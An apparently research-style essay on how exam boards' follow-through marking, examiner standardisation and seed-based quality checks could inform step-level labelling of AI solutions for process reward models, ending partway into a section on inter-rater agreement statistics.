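Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025), for a paper sat mostly by 16-year-olds, uses two notations for follow-through, one stricter than the other. A number in inverted commas has to come from a correct method, so it can be wrong only through an arithmetic slip. A word in square brackets stands for whatever value the candidate believes that quantity to be. One question asks how many bags of material will cover a shaded area, at 12.5 square units per bag. The mark for finding the area requires "112" − "38.4...", so both numbers must come from a correct method. The mark for finding the number of bags requires only [area] ÷ 12.5, so any area will do, but a length won't. A labelling rubric could use the same notation to show,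 for each step, whether the inherited value must come from a correct method.

Pearson Edexcel also requires visible working before an examiner can give follow-through credit for a calculation with several stages, even if there is obviously only one way the student could have reached the answer. For a single calculation, the examiner can give the credit without seeing the working.

The rule is stricter for questions that give the result and ask the candidate to show it. Qualifications Scotland's *Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2026) normally rule out follow-through on the last mark. A candidate who has already made an error can usually reach the printed result only by making another. The same applies when an AI model is asked to prove a stated theorem.

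### Errors that make the problem easier

Losing the 9 made the candidate's equation easier to solve, which matters under the Scottish rule on difficulty. Qualifications Scotland gives a similar example in which a candidate has to solve x² + 5x + 7 = 9x + 4. This simplifies to x² − 4x + 3 = 0, but the candidate leaves out the square and writes x − 4x + 3 = 0. If the candidate then gives x = 1, the marker withholds two marks, one for the copying error and one because the candidate is no longer solving a quadratic. But if the next line is (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0, the candidate clearly had the quadratic in mind and gets both marks.

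The IB leaves more to the examiner's judgement. If an error makes the question much simpler, the examiner should consider what each mark is for and how it applies to the simpler version, then give fewer follow-through marks.

Several boards have a similar condition for misreads, where a candidate copies a number wrongly. In AQA's example, a candidate who misreads their own 12.5 as 15.2 loses the accuracy mark but keeps all three method marks, because the misread has not made the question easier. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Mark Scheme* (2023) is more generous, deducting one mark if the candidate uses the wrong number consistently and the difficulty and method stay the same.

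The lost 9 falls between the two Scottish examples. The candidate still has a quadratic with two solutions, but solving it takes less skill. An examiner following the IB's advice might withhold the mark for the values of x and still give the last mark, because finding the points takes almost as much work as before. The candidate would then get 3 out of 5.

This rule matters when a label earns the model credit, because otherwise the model could gain from a mistake that leaves it with less to do. The rule isn't needed when the label records only whether a step is correct, since the line 3x(x − 4) = 0 follows from the line before it, however easy it was to write.

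### Errors that undermine later work

Some errors leave later work just as difficult but undermine it in another way. In one of the Scottish questions, candidates have to solve log₂x + log₂(x + 2) = 3. The correct working gives x(x + 2) = 2³ = 8, and so x = 2.

| Candidate's equation | The error | What follows | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(x + 2) = 6 | Works out 2³ as 6 | x² + 2x − 6 = 0, solved correctly | 3 of 4 |
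| x(x + 2) = 3 | Drops the logarithm | x² + 2x − 3 = 0, solved correctly | 1 of 4 |

Both candidates solve a quadratic correctly. A candidate can earn the marks for this only if the quadratic comes from applying the laws of logarithms, and the second candidate's does not.

The Scottish instructions are more lenient about impossible values. In another question, a candidate who misuses Pythagoras' theorem gets √194/13, or about 1.07, for a sine, although no sine can be greater than 1. The candidate can still earn all the later marks, because the instructions for this question tell markers not to penalise such values.

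AI markers have trouble with this distinction. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a student who substituted a wrong value when calculating a field. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip, carried the error forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker decided that the substitution invalidated both the field and the acceleration calculated from it, and gave 1 out of 5.

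A clearer case comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026), where a proof about sharing cupcakes uses Hall's theorem, a result about matching the members of two groups. The solver had set up the wrong groups, so applying the theorem to them was meaningless. The paper treats zero as the right mark, but a model that marked the proof in the ordinary way added up credit for each item in the rubric and gave too high a mark. A majority vote among repeated attempts at marking wouldn't have helped, because they all contained the same misjudgement.

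The condition in Numbas explains this case. Follow-through makes sense if a marker can say what should follow from the wrong result. A marker can say what follows from a derivative of 3x² − 12x, but there is no correct way to continue from groups that don't fit the problem.

### What follow-through costs markers

Normally, a marker compares each line with the scheme. After a candidate makes an error, the marker has to work out new right answers for that candidate alone, which takes longer and gives the marker more chances to make a mistake.

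The evidence that this makes marking less accurate is weak. In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects* (2007), Suto and Nadas looked for features of questions that are associated with marking accuracy. Groups of markers had already marked 20 mathematics questions from a 2005 exam for 16-year-olds. The Principal Examiner, who had led the marking, then rated each question on a list of features. Suto and Nadas concluded that four of these features combine with question difficulty and marking complexity to influence accuracy: whether the question has a context, whether it allows alternative answers, how hard the examiner thinks it is to mark, and whether it involves follow-through marks.

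Suto and Nadas do not report how large the effect of follow-through was, or whether it was associated with higher or lower accuracy. Lower seems more likely, given the extra work. But the finding rests on one examiner's ratings of 20 questions, and follow-through was not among the seven features they identified for physics. They also define follow-through marks as marks contingent on other marks in the question, which sounds more like dependent marks. Anyone who wants to know how follow-through affects the accuracy of step labels will have to measure it.

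### How much later work should count

Pearson and Penna tested whether follow-through work should earn full credit or only part of it. They used 57 students' answers to an assessment on levelling, which surveyors use to measure differences in height. Half the marks were for a table with 30 boxes to fill in, most of which depended on earlier ones. The other half were for a question in four parts, three of which formed a chain. They calculated every student's mark five times, giving 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the usual credit for answers that were wrong only because of an earlier error.

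Pearson and Penna recommend 25% or 50%, and have used 25% in later assessments. One reason is that the marks at 75% and 100% were skewed towards the high end, with means of about 65%, and failed a test for a normal distribution. The marks at 0%, 25% and 50% passed the test, with means between 60% and 63%. They then ruled out 0% because it can't distinguish a student who made one early mistake from a student who made several.

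The objections to judging an assessment by its bell curve apply here too. The test also gives no reason to prefer 25% to 50%. The class mean differed by only about five points between no follow-through and full follow-through, so the choice made little difference to most students.

Pearson and Penna's practical reason is better. Engineers can often check a final answer, so a student who hands in a badly wrong one has missed a chance to notice the mistake. In their example, a student assesses whether a building is structurally sound, gets a catastrophically wrong answer and still earns nearly full marks.

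But giving less credit for all later work is a crude way to penalise a missed check, because the penalty depends on where the error happened. Suppose a solution has T equally weighted steps, each depending on the one before. If the solver makes one error, at step k, and later steps count at a fraction w, then:

score = (k − 1 + w(T − k)) / T

In a table of 30 boxes where w is 25%, a slip in the first box leaves a score of 24%, while the same slip in the last box leaves 97%. With full follow-through, the score is 97% in both cases. This is the extreme case, because only some of the boxes in the real table depended on all the earlier ones.

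Full follow-through is based on the principle, which Pearson and Penna attribute to Ashton and Beevers (2002), that a student should lose marks only once for each mistake. AI markers can break this principle without anyone intending it. Ma and colleagues found that their automatic grader, ProofGrader, sometimes penalised the same flaw twice, first by withholding the points that depended on it and then by deducting more for a major error. It could give 0 out of 7 to a solution with substantial progress.

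A mark scheme can keep this principle and still deal with the unsafe building by giving a separate mark for checking the answer. A student who misses the check then loses that mark, but a student whose error no check would have revealed loses nothing extra.

### Why most AI datasets stop at the first error

AI researchers usually give a different reason for ignoring later steps: it is unclear what it means for a step to be correct once it follows a mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, say that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness "ill-defined". Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also define their labels by the first error because later errors may be ambiguous.

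*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives an example in which a model evaluating a logical expression drops a pair of brackets in its second step, which changes the order of operations. Some of its later steps correctly evaluate the new expression. The researchers could have judged those steps either by the line before them or by the original problem. They avoided this choice by discarding everything after the first error in every solution.

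Exam boards decide how to mark the steps after a mistake every year, on a very large scale. They count a later step as right if it follows from what the candidate has already written, so steps that correctly evaluate the new expression would pass. A developer could instead judge each step against the original problem, which gives an equally definite answer. "So x = 0 or x = 4" is right by the first standard and wrong by the second. For most slips, then, there are two clear ways to define a correct later step, and the developer has to pick one. The term "ill-defined" better describes cases like the cupcake proof.

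A stronger reason to stop is that it saves the labeller work. In the PRM800K solution about 20! and 200,000, the labeller judged three steps instead of sixteen. The other thirteen would also have been harder to label, because some depended on a wrong factorisation that the labeller would have had to carry forward.

Developers who stop at the first error can treat the later steps in two ways. First-error labelling leaves them blank. Whole-prefix labelling marks them all wrong, because each label describes the entire solution up to that point, including the earlier error. Jia and colleagues define their labels this way. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2025) uses a program to find the first mistake, then gives that step and every later one a negative label.

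The choice affects what a PRM can learn. In Gadetsky and colleagues' formulation, if rₜ is the PRM's probability that step t is correct, then the probability that the first error is at step j is:

P(j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

If the PRM gives the first two steps of the stationary-points solution probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being correct, the chance that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The last three steps don't appear in the calculation, so the PRM learns nothing from them. With whole-prefix labels it does learn from them, but it learns to give "So 3x(x − 4) = 0" the same score as the line that dropped the 9. That score is misleading if people take it to rate the step itself rather than the solution so far.

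The table shows the three sets of labels for the candidate's solution.

| Step | First-error | Whole-prefix | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The derivative must be zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The derivative is 3x² − 12x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. So 3x(x − 4) = 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 4. So x = 0 or x = 4 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 5. The points are (0, 2) and (4, 6) | – | 0 | 1 |
| **Mean of the labels given** | **0.50** | **0.20** | **0.80** |

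If the last three steps each get Pearson and Penna's 25% credit, the follow-through mean falls to (1 + 0 + 3 × 0.25)/5 = 0.35. With 50% credit, it is 0.50. First-error labelling also gives 0.50, but it averages only the first two steps instead of all five, so the two figures don't mean the same thing.

### Solutions that repair a mistake

Reasoning models often notice their own mistakes, but whole-prefix labels count an error against every later line, so a model that corrects its error gets no credit.

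Exam boards give credit for corrections. Cambridge lets candidates recover within their working, for example when a line is badly written but the next line makes its meaning clear. Scottish and AQA markers ignore crossed-out work that the candidate has replaced.

Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader did badly at marking solutions in which a model made a mistake and then started again. On one olympiad problem, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote some incorrect equations, drew a false conclusion, then started again and gave a valid argument. Human graders mark the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader combined all the attempts and often gave a mark close to zero.

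PRMs have similar trouble. *Beyond the First Error* tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. The solutions in one set had no errors, and those in the other had errors that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged a solution correct.

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
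| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The researchers count every rejection as a mistake by the PRM. But for a PRM that learned to flag any solution with a wrong step, rejecting the second set would be correct under that standard. Part of the drop therefore comes from a difference in what the labels mean.

They gave a language model two rules for labelling steps after an error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the error is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the error, or starts a sound new approach, is correct. A PRM they trained on 1.7 million samples labelled this way had an F1 of 82.8 on a test of individual steps, compared with 76.8 for the best of the other PRMs. A PRM trained on PRM800K labelled 96% of the correct steps as correct, but only 64% of the steps it labelled correct were. That may again reflect its training. "So 3x(x − 4) = 0" is wrong under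 the propagation rule, but a PRM that judged the line by itself would pass it.

A fairer comparison used the same solutions with different labels. When choosing among 64 solutions, a PRM trained on the new labels picked a right answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for one trained on rollout labels. The researchers didn't test the language model's labels without the two rules, so it isn't clear how much of this small gain came from the rules.

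Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repair into the PRM itself. For each step, their model estimates the probability α that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability β that it repairs a flawed one. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is:

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose p is 0.10 after the candidate's third line, and the next line is "Wait, I lost the 9." If α is 0.02 and β is 0.80, p rises to 0.82. If the model doesn't allow for repair, β is always zero and p stays at about 0.10, as it would with whole-prefix labels.

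When Gan and colleagues fixed β at zero, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% when the PRM chose among partial solutions during a search, and from 74.4% to 73.6% when it chose among finished ones. F1 on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 64.5. The larger drop in the search makes sense, because a PRM that can't recognise a repair will abandon partial solutions that have recovered. The PRM's human labels came from PRM800K, which has few labels after an error, so it probably learned about repair mostly from whether final answers were right.

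None of these methods gives follow-through credit, because they all treat correct work on a wrong value as wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, comes closer. If a model wrongly reports a dog bark and later uses the bark to choose an answer, annotators mark the later step wrong but record that it follows from the original error. A later step that only restates or organises earlier steps, without relying further on the error, can still count as correct.

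It also matters which step a correction applies to. When Xie, Xu and colleagues ask a language model to judge a step that later work corrects, they tell it to check whether the error began in that step or elsewhere.

Here is how the conventions would apply if the candidate had noticed the missing 9.

| Step | First-error | Whole-prefix | Whole-prefix with repair | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
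| 1. The derivative must be zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The derivative is 3x² − 12x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. So 3x(x − 4) = 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Wait, I lost the 9. It is 3x² − 12x + 9 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. So x = 1 or x = 3 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. The points are (1, 6) and (3, 2) | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Follow-through labels give steps 3 and 4 the same score, although step 3 continues the mistake and step 4 fixes it. Only the labels with repair mark step 4 as the correction.

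### Choosing a convention

First-error labels are enough for a PRM that only has to find where a solution first goes wrong, which is what ProcessBench tests. They also take the least work to collect. But someone who wants to correct a whole solution needs to know about every separate mistake. Follow-through labels identify these mistakes because they mark a later step wrong only if it adds a new error.

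Follow-through labels are a poor way to rank finished solutions. A 50-step solution with one early slip has a mean label of 0.98, even if its final answer is wrong. If a PRM scored each step of a sound solution slightly below 1, it could easily rank that solution lower. Whole-prefix labels with repair are more suitable, because the last label shows whether the finished argument still depends on a mistake.

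Training is the use of step labels most like an exam, because it aims to encourage good work as well as detect bad work. Whole-prefix labels would discourage the candidate's correct factorising as well as the slip. Follow-through labels avoid this, but they need the exam boards' limits on credit after an error that makes the problem easier or leaves nothing sound to continue from. They also need to give extra credit for corrections, or a model that corrects its mistake will get little more credit than one that carries on.

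A developer who wants the labels for more than one purpose could ask labellers two questions about every step:

- Does this step introduce a new mistake?
- After this step, does the solution still depend on a mistake that nobody has corrected?

For the repaired solution, the answers to the first question are no, yes, no, no, no, no, and the answers to the second are no, yes, yes, no, no, no. These answers determine all four columns of the table. Labellers would have to read every solution to the end, so a sensible start would be a few hundred solutions that PRM800K's labellers left unfinished. None of the experiments above compares follow-through labels with whole-prefix labels on the same solutions, and this sample would make that comparison possible.

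## Selecting, training and checking the markers

A rubric works only if the people using it understand it and keep applying it consistently. Exam boards test this before marking starts and throughout marking. Developers who collect step labels can copy most of the procedure but will need to change some of the numbers.

### From recruitment to live marking

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes the current marking procedure in *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). GCSEs and A levels are the country's main school exams, which students take at about 16 and 18. Most examiners are current or former teachers. On average, they have taught for 20 years and marked exams for 10.

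Before live marking, examiners go through standardisation, or training on shared examples. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) describes its traditional form. Examiners mark a small practice sample, then attend a meeting where the Principal Examiner explains the mark scheme, supervises some marking and discusses candidates' answers. Each examiner then marks another sample, which a senior examiner reviews. Anyone who isn't consistent enough gets feedback and has to submit a further sample before marking live work.

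An examiner can pass this test by giving the right marks for the wrong reasons. *Online standardisation*, a study of remote training, stresses that examiners need to know whether they awarded a mark for the intended reason, and suggests giving them written reasons for the definitive marks. Trainee labellers also need to know why the senior labellers rejected a step.

Once live marking starts, most boards that mark on screen use seed responses, which senior examiners have already given a definitive mark. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. They arrive at unpredictable times, and the examiner can't tell them from other responses. The candidate gets the definitive mark whatever mark the examiner gives.

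The board then checks whether the examiner's mark is within tolerance, which *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* defines as a range around the senior examiner's mark. If the definitive mark is 6 and the tolerance is one mark, the examiner can give 5, 6 or 7. The board may give guidance to an examiner who falls outside the range, pause them for retraining, or stop them altogether. When the exam board OCR stops an examiner, someone else re-marks all the live scripts that examiner has marked, according to Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*

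### Who can mark

Suto and Nadas tested whether markers need experience of teaching and examining. They recruited six experts and six graduates for mathematics, and the same numbers for physics. The experts had taught and marked, while the graduates had a relevant degree but had done neither. Everyone marked the same answers to questions from exams for 16-year-olds.

After a standardisation meeting, the two groups' accuracy differed significantly on only 1 of 20 mathematics questions and 2 of 13 physics questions, and the differences were small. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in every 20 questions. But with only six people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

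The meeting lasted five or six hours and covered every question. The table shows how often markers gave exactly the same mark as the Principal Examiner before and after the meeting. The complex questions are those where a marker has to evaluate an answer instead of looking for a particular word or number.

| Markers | All questions, before | All questions, after | Complex questions, before | Complex questions, after |
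|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics experts | 90% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Mathematics graduates | 84% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| Physics experts | 83% | 85% | 76% | 79% |
| Physics graduates | 76% | 84% | 67% | 77% |

The graduates improved much more than the experts, especially on complex questions. There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The answers marked after the meeting were also different from those marked before it, and may have been easier. That wouldn't explain why the graduates improved more, though, because the experts marked the same two sets.

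Markers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In mathematics, the experts were more confident than the graduates, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy in either group. In physics, more confident experts were more accurate, but more confident graduates were less accurate. A labelling project that reviews only the steps its labellers feel unsure about will therefore miss some of their mistakes.

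A later study separated teaching experience from marking experience. In *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) had five groups of seven to nine people mark 50 answers to each of 23 biology questions.

| Group | Average exact agreement with the Principal Examiner |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers who had never examined | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 89% |
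| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People without a degree | 87% |

All five groups marked the 13 simple questions almost perfectly. On the other ten, the best predictor of accuracy was a marker's highest level of education in any subject, followed by education in a relevant subject, then teaching experience and marking experience. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the group averages, where the largest gap is between teachers and biology graduates. The proposed explanation is that marking experience and general education were correlated in this sample, which makes their effects difficult to separate in such small groups.

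*The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses* (Suto, Bramley and Black, 2010) cites a further analysis of biology marking, in which the amount of training a marker had needed to reach the minimum standard was the best predictor of later accuracy, better than education or experience. So a developer hiring labellers would do better to recruit fairly widely and test people on the actual task than to select them by their CVs.

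This advice applies to problems that labellers could solve themselves. In school science, even the boundaries between subjects may not matter much. Pointer, in *Who should mark our science exams?*, found that AQA's science markers were about equally good at biology, chemistry and physics, even on the seeds that were hardest to mark. But Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. On problems like these, a labeller would need to qualify separately in each specialism.

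### Which kind of training to use

The form of training seems to matter less than whether markers get any. In a second experiment that Suto, Greatorex and Nádas analysed, 29 experienced biology examiners each received two of three kinds of training: a meeting, personal feedback, or the Principal Examiner's marks with written explanations. Exact agreement rose from 74% to between 77% and 80%, and no combination was significantly better than another. Training greatly improved agreement on one question, but on another, agreement stayed the same or fell.

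AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for Ofqual, found several studies in which online training led to marking of about the same quality as in-person training. In an American study of essay marking, the in-person training took three times as long. The review also warns against judging training by whether markers like it. In at least one study, the markers whose work improved disliked the training, and those whose work did not improve liked it.

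*Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* reports that earlier research had cast doubt on whether meetings help experienced examiners at all. Most AI labellers will be new to the task, so they are more like the graduates, who benefited most. A remote project can probably train them with examples that come with explanations, as long as it then tests them on solutions they haven't seen.

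### Marking the same work twice

Some boards also use blind double marking, mainly for longer answers. They select a random sample of responses, and two examiners mark each one without seeing the other's mark. Rhead and colleagues describe two ways of settling a difference. Under one, the candidate gets the higher mark unless the two differ by more than a set tolerance. Under the other, the second examiner is always senior, and their mark stands.

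Most of the evidence for marking work more than once comes from essays. *Review of double marking research* (2014) describes a 1966 experiment with 500 English essays, in which marking by one person was significantly less reliable than marking by several.

The higher-mark rule gives candidates the benefit of the doubt, but it would be risky for step labels because it would accept a step whenever either labeller did. Suppose each labeller accepts 10% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. The rule would then accept 19% of wrong steps and reject only 1% of correct ones, and training would reinforce the wrong steps it accepted.

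Requiring both labellers to accept a step reverses the two figures, so it would reject 19% of correct steps. The choice can greatly change a dataset, as it did with Uesato and colleagues' two raters. Having a senior labeller label the solution separately and make the final decision avoids either bias, but costs more.

### How senior examiners fix definitive marks

One or more senior examiners, often including the Principal Examiner, usually decide the definitive mark for each seed. Rhead and colleagues note that the boards keep no formal record of who took part in each decision.

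Suto, Bramley and Black studied five meetings, each for a different exam, in which panels of examiners fixed definitive marks for 2,025 responses. For each response, two observers at the meetings recorded how long the discussion took, how hard it was to agree, and how far the panel encouraged and discussed different views. In all five subjects, discussion time and difficulty in agreeing strongly predicted how well ordinary markers later agreed with the definitive mark. The openness of the discussion predicted agreement in only some subjects.

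This is probably because a response that divides senior examiners also divides other markers. A labelling project can time its panel's discussions and record any dissent to predict, before live work starts, which seeds labellers are likely to disagree on. This takes almost no extra work.

A senior examiner's mark is also not always the best available. Benton compared senior examiners' definitive marks with the average marks of at least five ordinary examiners on 10,786 seed scripts from 724 OCR exam papers, to see which better predicted candidates' results in other exams.

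| Subjects | Correlation using the definitive mark | Correlation using the average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern languages | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| All others | 0.744 | 0.771 |

In every group, the average of the ordinary examiners' marks predicted results in other exams slightly better than the senior examiner's mark did, although the difference was very small in science and mathematics. Better prediction doesn't necessarily mean more accurate marking, because ordinary examiners may be more influenced by signs of general ability, but Benton finds this explanation far-fetched. The results suggest that one careful senior labeller can label mathematical steps nearly as well as a crowd, though a crowd is still useful for finding the senior labeller's mistakes.

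### When the definitive mark is wrong

Rhead and colleagues warn that a definitive mark may be wrong if it differs from the mark that examiners most often give. If 20 labellers each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, the chance that more than half of them would reject a correct label would be less than one in a million. But their mistakes are not independent, because a subtle flaw can mislead everybody in the same way. So when most labellers disagree with a seed's label, that is a reason to review the label, but not to overrule it automatically.

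Experts' reference solutions can also be wrong. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues at first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several of the physics problems. When they consulted the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

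*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed six sets of test problems, with each problem going to a reviewer who knew the field, and identified 308 errors. The model made only 19 of these, graders made 95 by rejecting correct answers, and the remaining 194 came from problems with a wrong reference solution, an ambiguous question or a missing assumption.

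For four of the six sets, the reviewers looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by a strong model, so we can infer little from these proportions about problems in general. But in the physics section of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, the reviewers found faults in 86 of the 202 questions (43%). The true share could be higher, because they didn't check the questions that the model got right.

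A faulty seed does more damage than a faulty test question. It makes good labellers look worse, and the project may then retrain them to make the same mistake. If one of the 25 seeds a labeller sees has a wrong label, labelling it correctly can lower their score by four percentage points.

### A protocol for step labels

The table adapts the exam procedure to a project where labellers mark the steps of AI solutions. The numbers are starting points that a project should adjust once it has its own results.

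| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making seeds | Two senior labellers label each solution separately, then agree on the labels. They record their reasons, how long they took and any other label they would accept. |
| Qualification | After studying explained examples, each labeller labels 30 new solutions. Those who fail get feedback and one more attempt, on a different set. |
| Seed rate | Seeds make up 5% of each labeller's work, with more of them near the start. |
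| Tolerance | The labeller must agree about whether the solution contains a mistake, and must place the first mistake at a step that the senior labellers accept. |
| Outside tolerance | The labeller gets the written reasons after one failure. After several, the project pauses and retrains them, and checks their recent work. |
| Escalation | A senior labeller decides any case that the rubric doesn't settle, and adds the ruling to the rubric. |
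| Double labelling | A senior labeller also labels a random 5% of live solutions without seeing the first labels. |
| Reviewing seeds | The panel looks again at any seed that most labellers fail. |

The qualification test lets through some weak labellers and rejects some good ones. OpenAI's screening for PRM800K had 30 questions and a pass mark of 75%. On a test like that, a labeller who agrees with the senior labellers 70% of the time has a 28% chance of passing, and one who agrees 85% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. Live seeds are therefore needed to catch the weak labellers who pass.

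A yes/no label can't be nearly right, so the tolerance applies to the position of the mistake. If the stationary-points solution is split after every term, a labeller could reasonably blame the missing 9 on either the piece where the derivative stops short or the next one. The senior labellers can list both positions as acceptable, but they shouldn't extend the tolerance to a labeller who marks the whole solution as sound.

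The remedy for a marker's failure should depend on its cause. *A study of hard-to-mark responses* distinguishes failures to follow the procedure and lapses of attention from uncertainty about what a response means or what mark it deserves. Retraining or a break may help with the first two, but a marker who can't tell whether an ambiguous line is an error needs a ruling.

Seeds should also include hard cases, such as a sound solution by an unusual method, a right answer reached by wrong working, or a mistake that the model later repairs. Rhead and colleagues point out that a seed many markers get wrong may be working as intended, and that removing such seeds would make the marking look better without improving it. But too many hard seeds make ordinary marking look worse than it is.

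The project can correct for this by counting hard and ordinary seeds separately. Suppose a labeller fails 4% of ordinary seeds and 30% of hard ones, and 10 of the 25 seeds are hard. The overall failure rate on seeds is 14.4%, but if only a tenth of live solutions are hard, the expected rate on live work is 6.6%.

Labellers must also not know a seed's correct label in advance. Rhead and colleagues warn that examiners sometimes meet a seed again after getting feedback on it, and that those who helped set a seed's definitive mark may later be given that seed to mark. In both cases, their marking looks more consistent than it is. A project should therefore stop giving a labeller a seed once it has been explained to them.

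### What AI projects check

PRM800K's check questions worked much like exam seeds. More recent projects have used other parts of the protocol. Ma and colleagues used more than one marker for some proofs, and QEDBENCH required written justifications, which would let a senior grader see why two experts disagreed.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical physics, checks its reference derivations against the source, reviews them analytically and, where possible, checks them by computer. It also keeps a record of each version. A similar record for seeds would let a developer recalculate every labeller's results after correcting a definitive label.

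*FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests AI agents on whole research projects, applied its rubrics to the papers and reports its contributors had supplied as references. Most scored 100%, but one original paper scored 50%, and another reference met only two of three essential requirements. A low score may mean that the rubric is wrong, or that the task requires work beyond the original paper. Scoring the references first lets developers find either problem before they use the rubric on a model.

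Checks like these improve the standard labellers work to, but only checks during the work can reveal that a labeller has become tired or careless.

### How much a 5% seed rate reveals

Suppose 20 labellers divide 10,000 solutions equally, and 5% of the solutions are seeds. Each labeller handles 500 solutions, of which 25 are seeds. If a labeller's true error rate is p and the number of seeds is n, the standard error of the measured rate is:

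√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an error rate of 10% and 25 seeds, the standard error is 6 percentage points. The table shows what a developer would know, at three seed rates, about a labeller who fails 8% of the seeds.

| Seed rate | Seeds per labeller | Failures | 95% confidence interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 2 | 2% to 25% |
| 10% | 50 | 4 | 3% to 19% |
| 20% | 100 | 8 | 4% to 15% |

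At a seed rate of 5%, a labeller who fails two seeds could be excellent or could be wrong on a quarter of solutions. An exam board learns more from the same rate because its examiners may mark far more items. An examiner who marks 4,000 short answers would see 200 seeds.

With 25 seeds, a developer can still identify the worst labellers. Suppose the project retrains anyone who fails four or more.

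| True error rate | Chance of failing at least four of 25 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 77% |

This rule would seldom catch a good labeller, and it would catch about three-quarters of those who get one solution in five wrong. But it would often catch them too late, because if the seeds are spread evenly, a labeller with that error rate fails a fourth seed after about 400 solutions on average, when most of the work is done.

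It would be better to put ten of the 25 seeds among the first 50 solutions and pause anyone who fails two or more of them. This would catch 62% of labellers with a 20% error rate after a tenth of their work, but it would also pause 9% of those with a 5% error rate. The other 15 seeds would be spread over the remaining 450 solutions to detect labellers who get worse.

Counting steps instead of solutions gives more data, but mistakes within a solution tend to cluster, because someone who misunderstands one line will often misjudge the next. If a labeller marks 25 seeds with 12 steps each, that gives 300 labels. With a correlation of 0.2 between labels in the same solution, they are worth about 94 independent ones. The standard error for a 10% error rate is then about 3 percentage points, compared with 6 when counting solutions.

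The developer also needs to know which kind of error a labeller makes. Most steps in a typical solution are correct, so a labeller who accepts everything can have a low error rate on steps while missing every mistake. If 12 of the 25 seeds contain a mistake and a labeller misses 20% of them, the standard error of that figure is between 11 and 12 points, which is too large to compare individual labellers. All 20 labellers together have 240 chances to miss a mistake, so the standard error for the group falls to about 2.6 points if each labeller gets different seeds.

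Giving everyone the same 25 seeds makes the figure for the whole team less reliable, because it depends on how hard those few solutions happen to be. But the senior labellers then prepare only 25 solutions instead of 500, and each seed gets 20 independent labels, which makes a wrong definitive label much easier to spot. The protocol's double labelling makes up for some of the lost reliability. It adds about 24 checks per labeller, drawn at random from the live work, so they contain the same mixture of easy and hard solutions.

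## Measuring how far markers agree, and what disagreement means

Seeds show how far one labeller's labels differ from those of the senior labellers. To judge a whole dataset, a developer also needs to know how far its labellers agree with each other. Several statistics measure this, and they can give very different impressions of the same labels.

### Five statistics from one table

Suppose a senior labeller and a newcomer each label the same 100 steps, using OpenAI's labels of −1 for a wrong step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a good one.

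| Senior's label | Newcomer: −1 | Newcomer: 0 | Newcomer: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 76 | 80 |
| **Total** | 6 | 8 | 86 | 100 |

| Statistic | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of steps with the same label from both | (4 + 3 + 76)/100 | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.83 − 0.702)/(1 − 0.702) | 0.43 |
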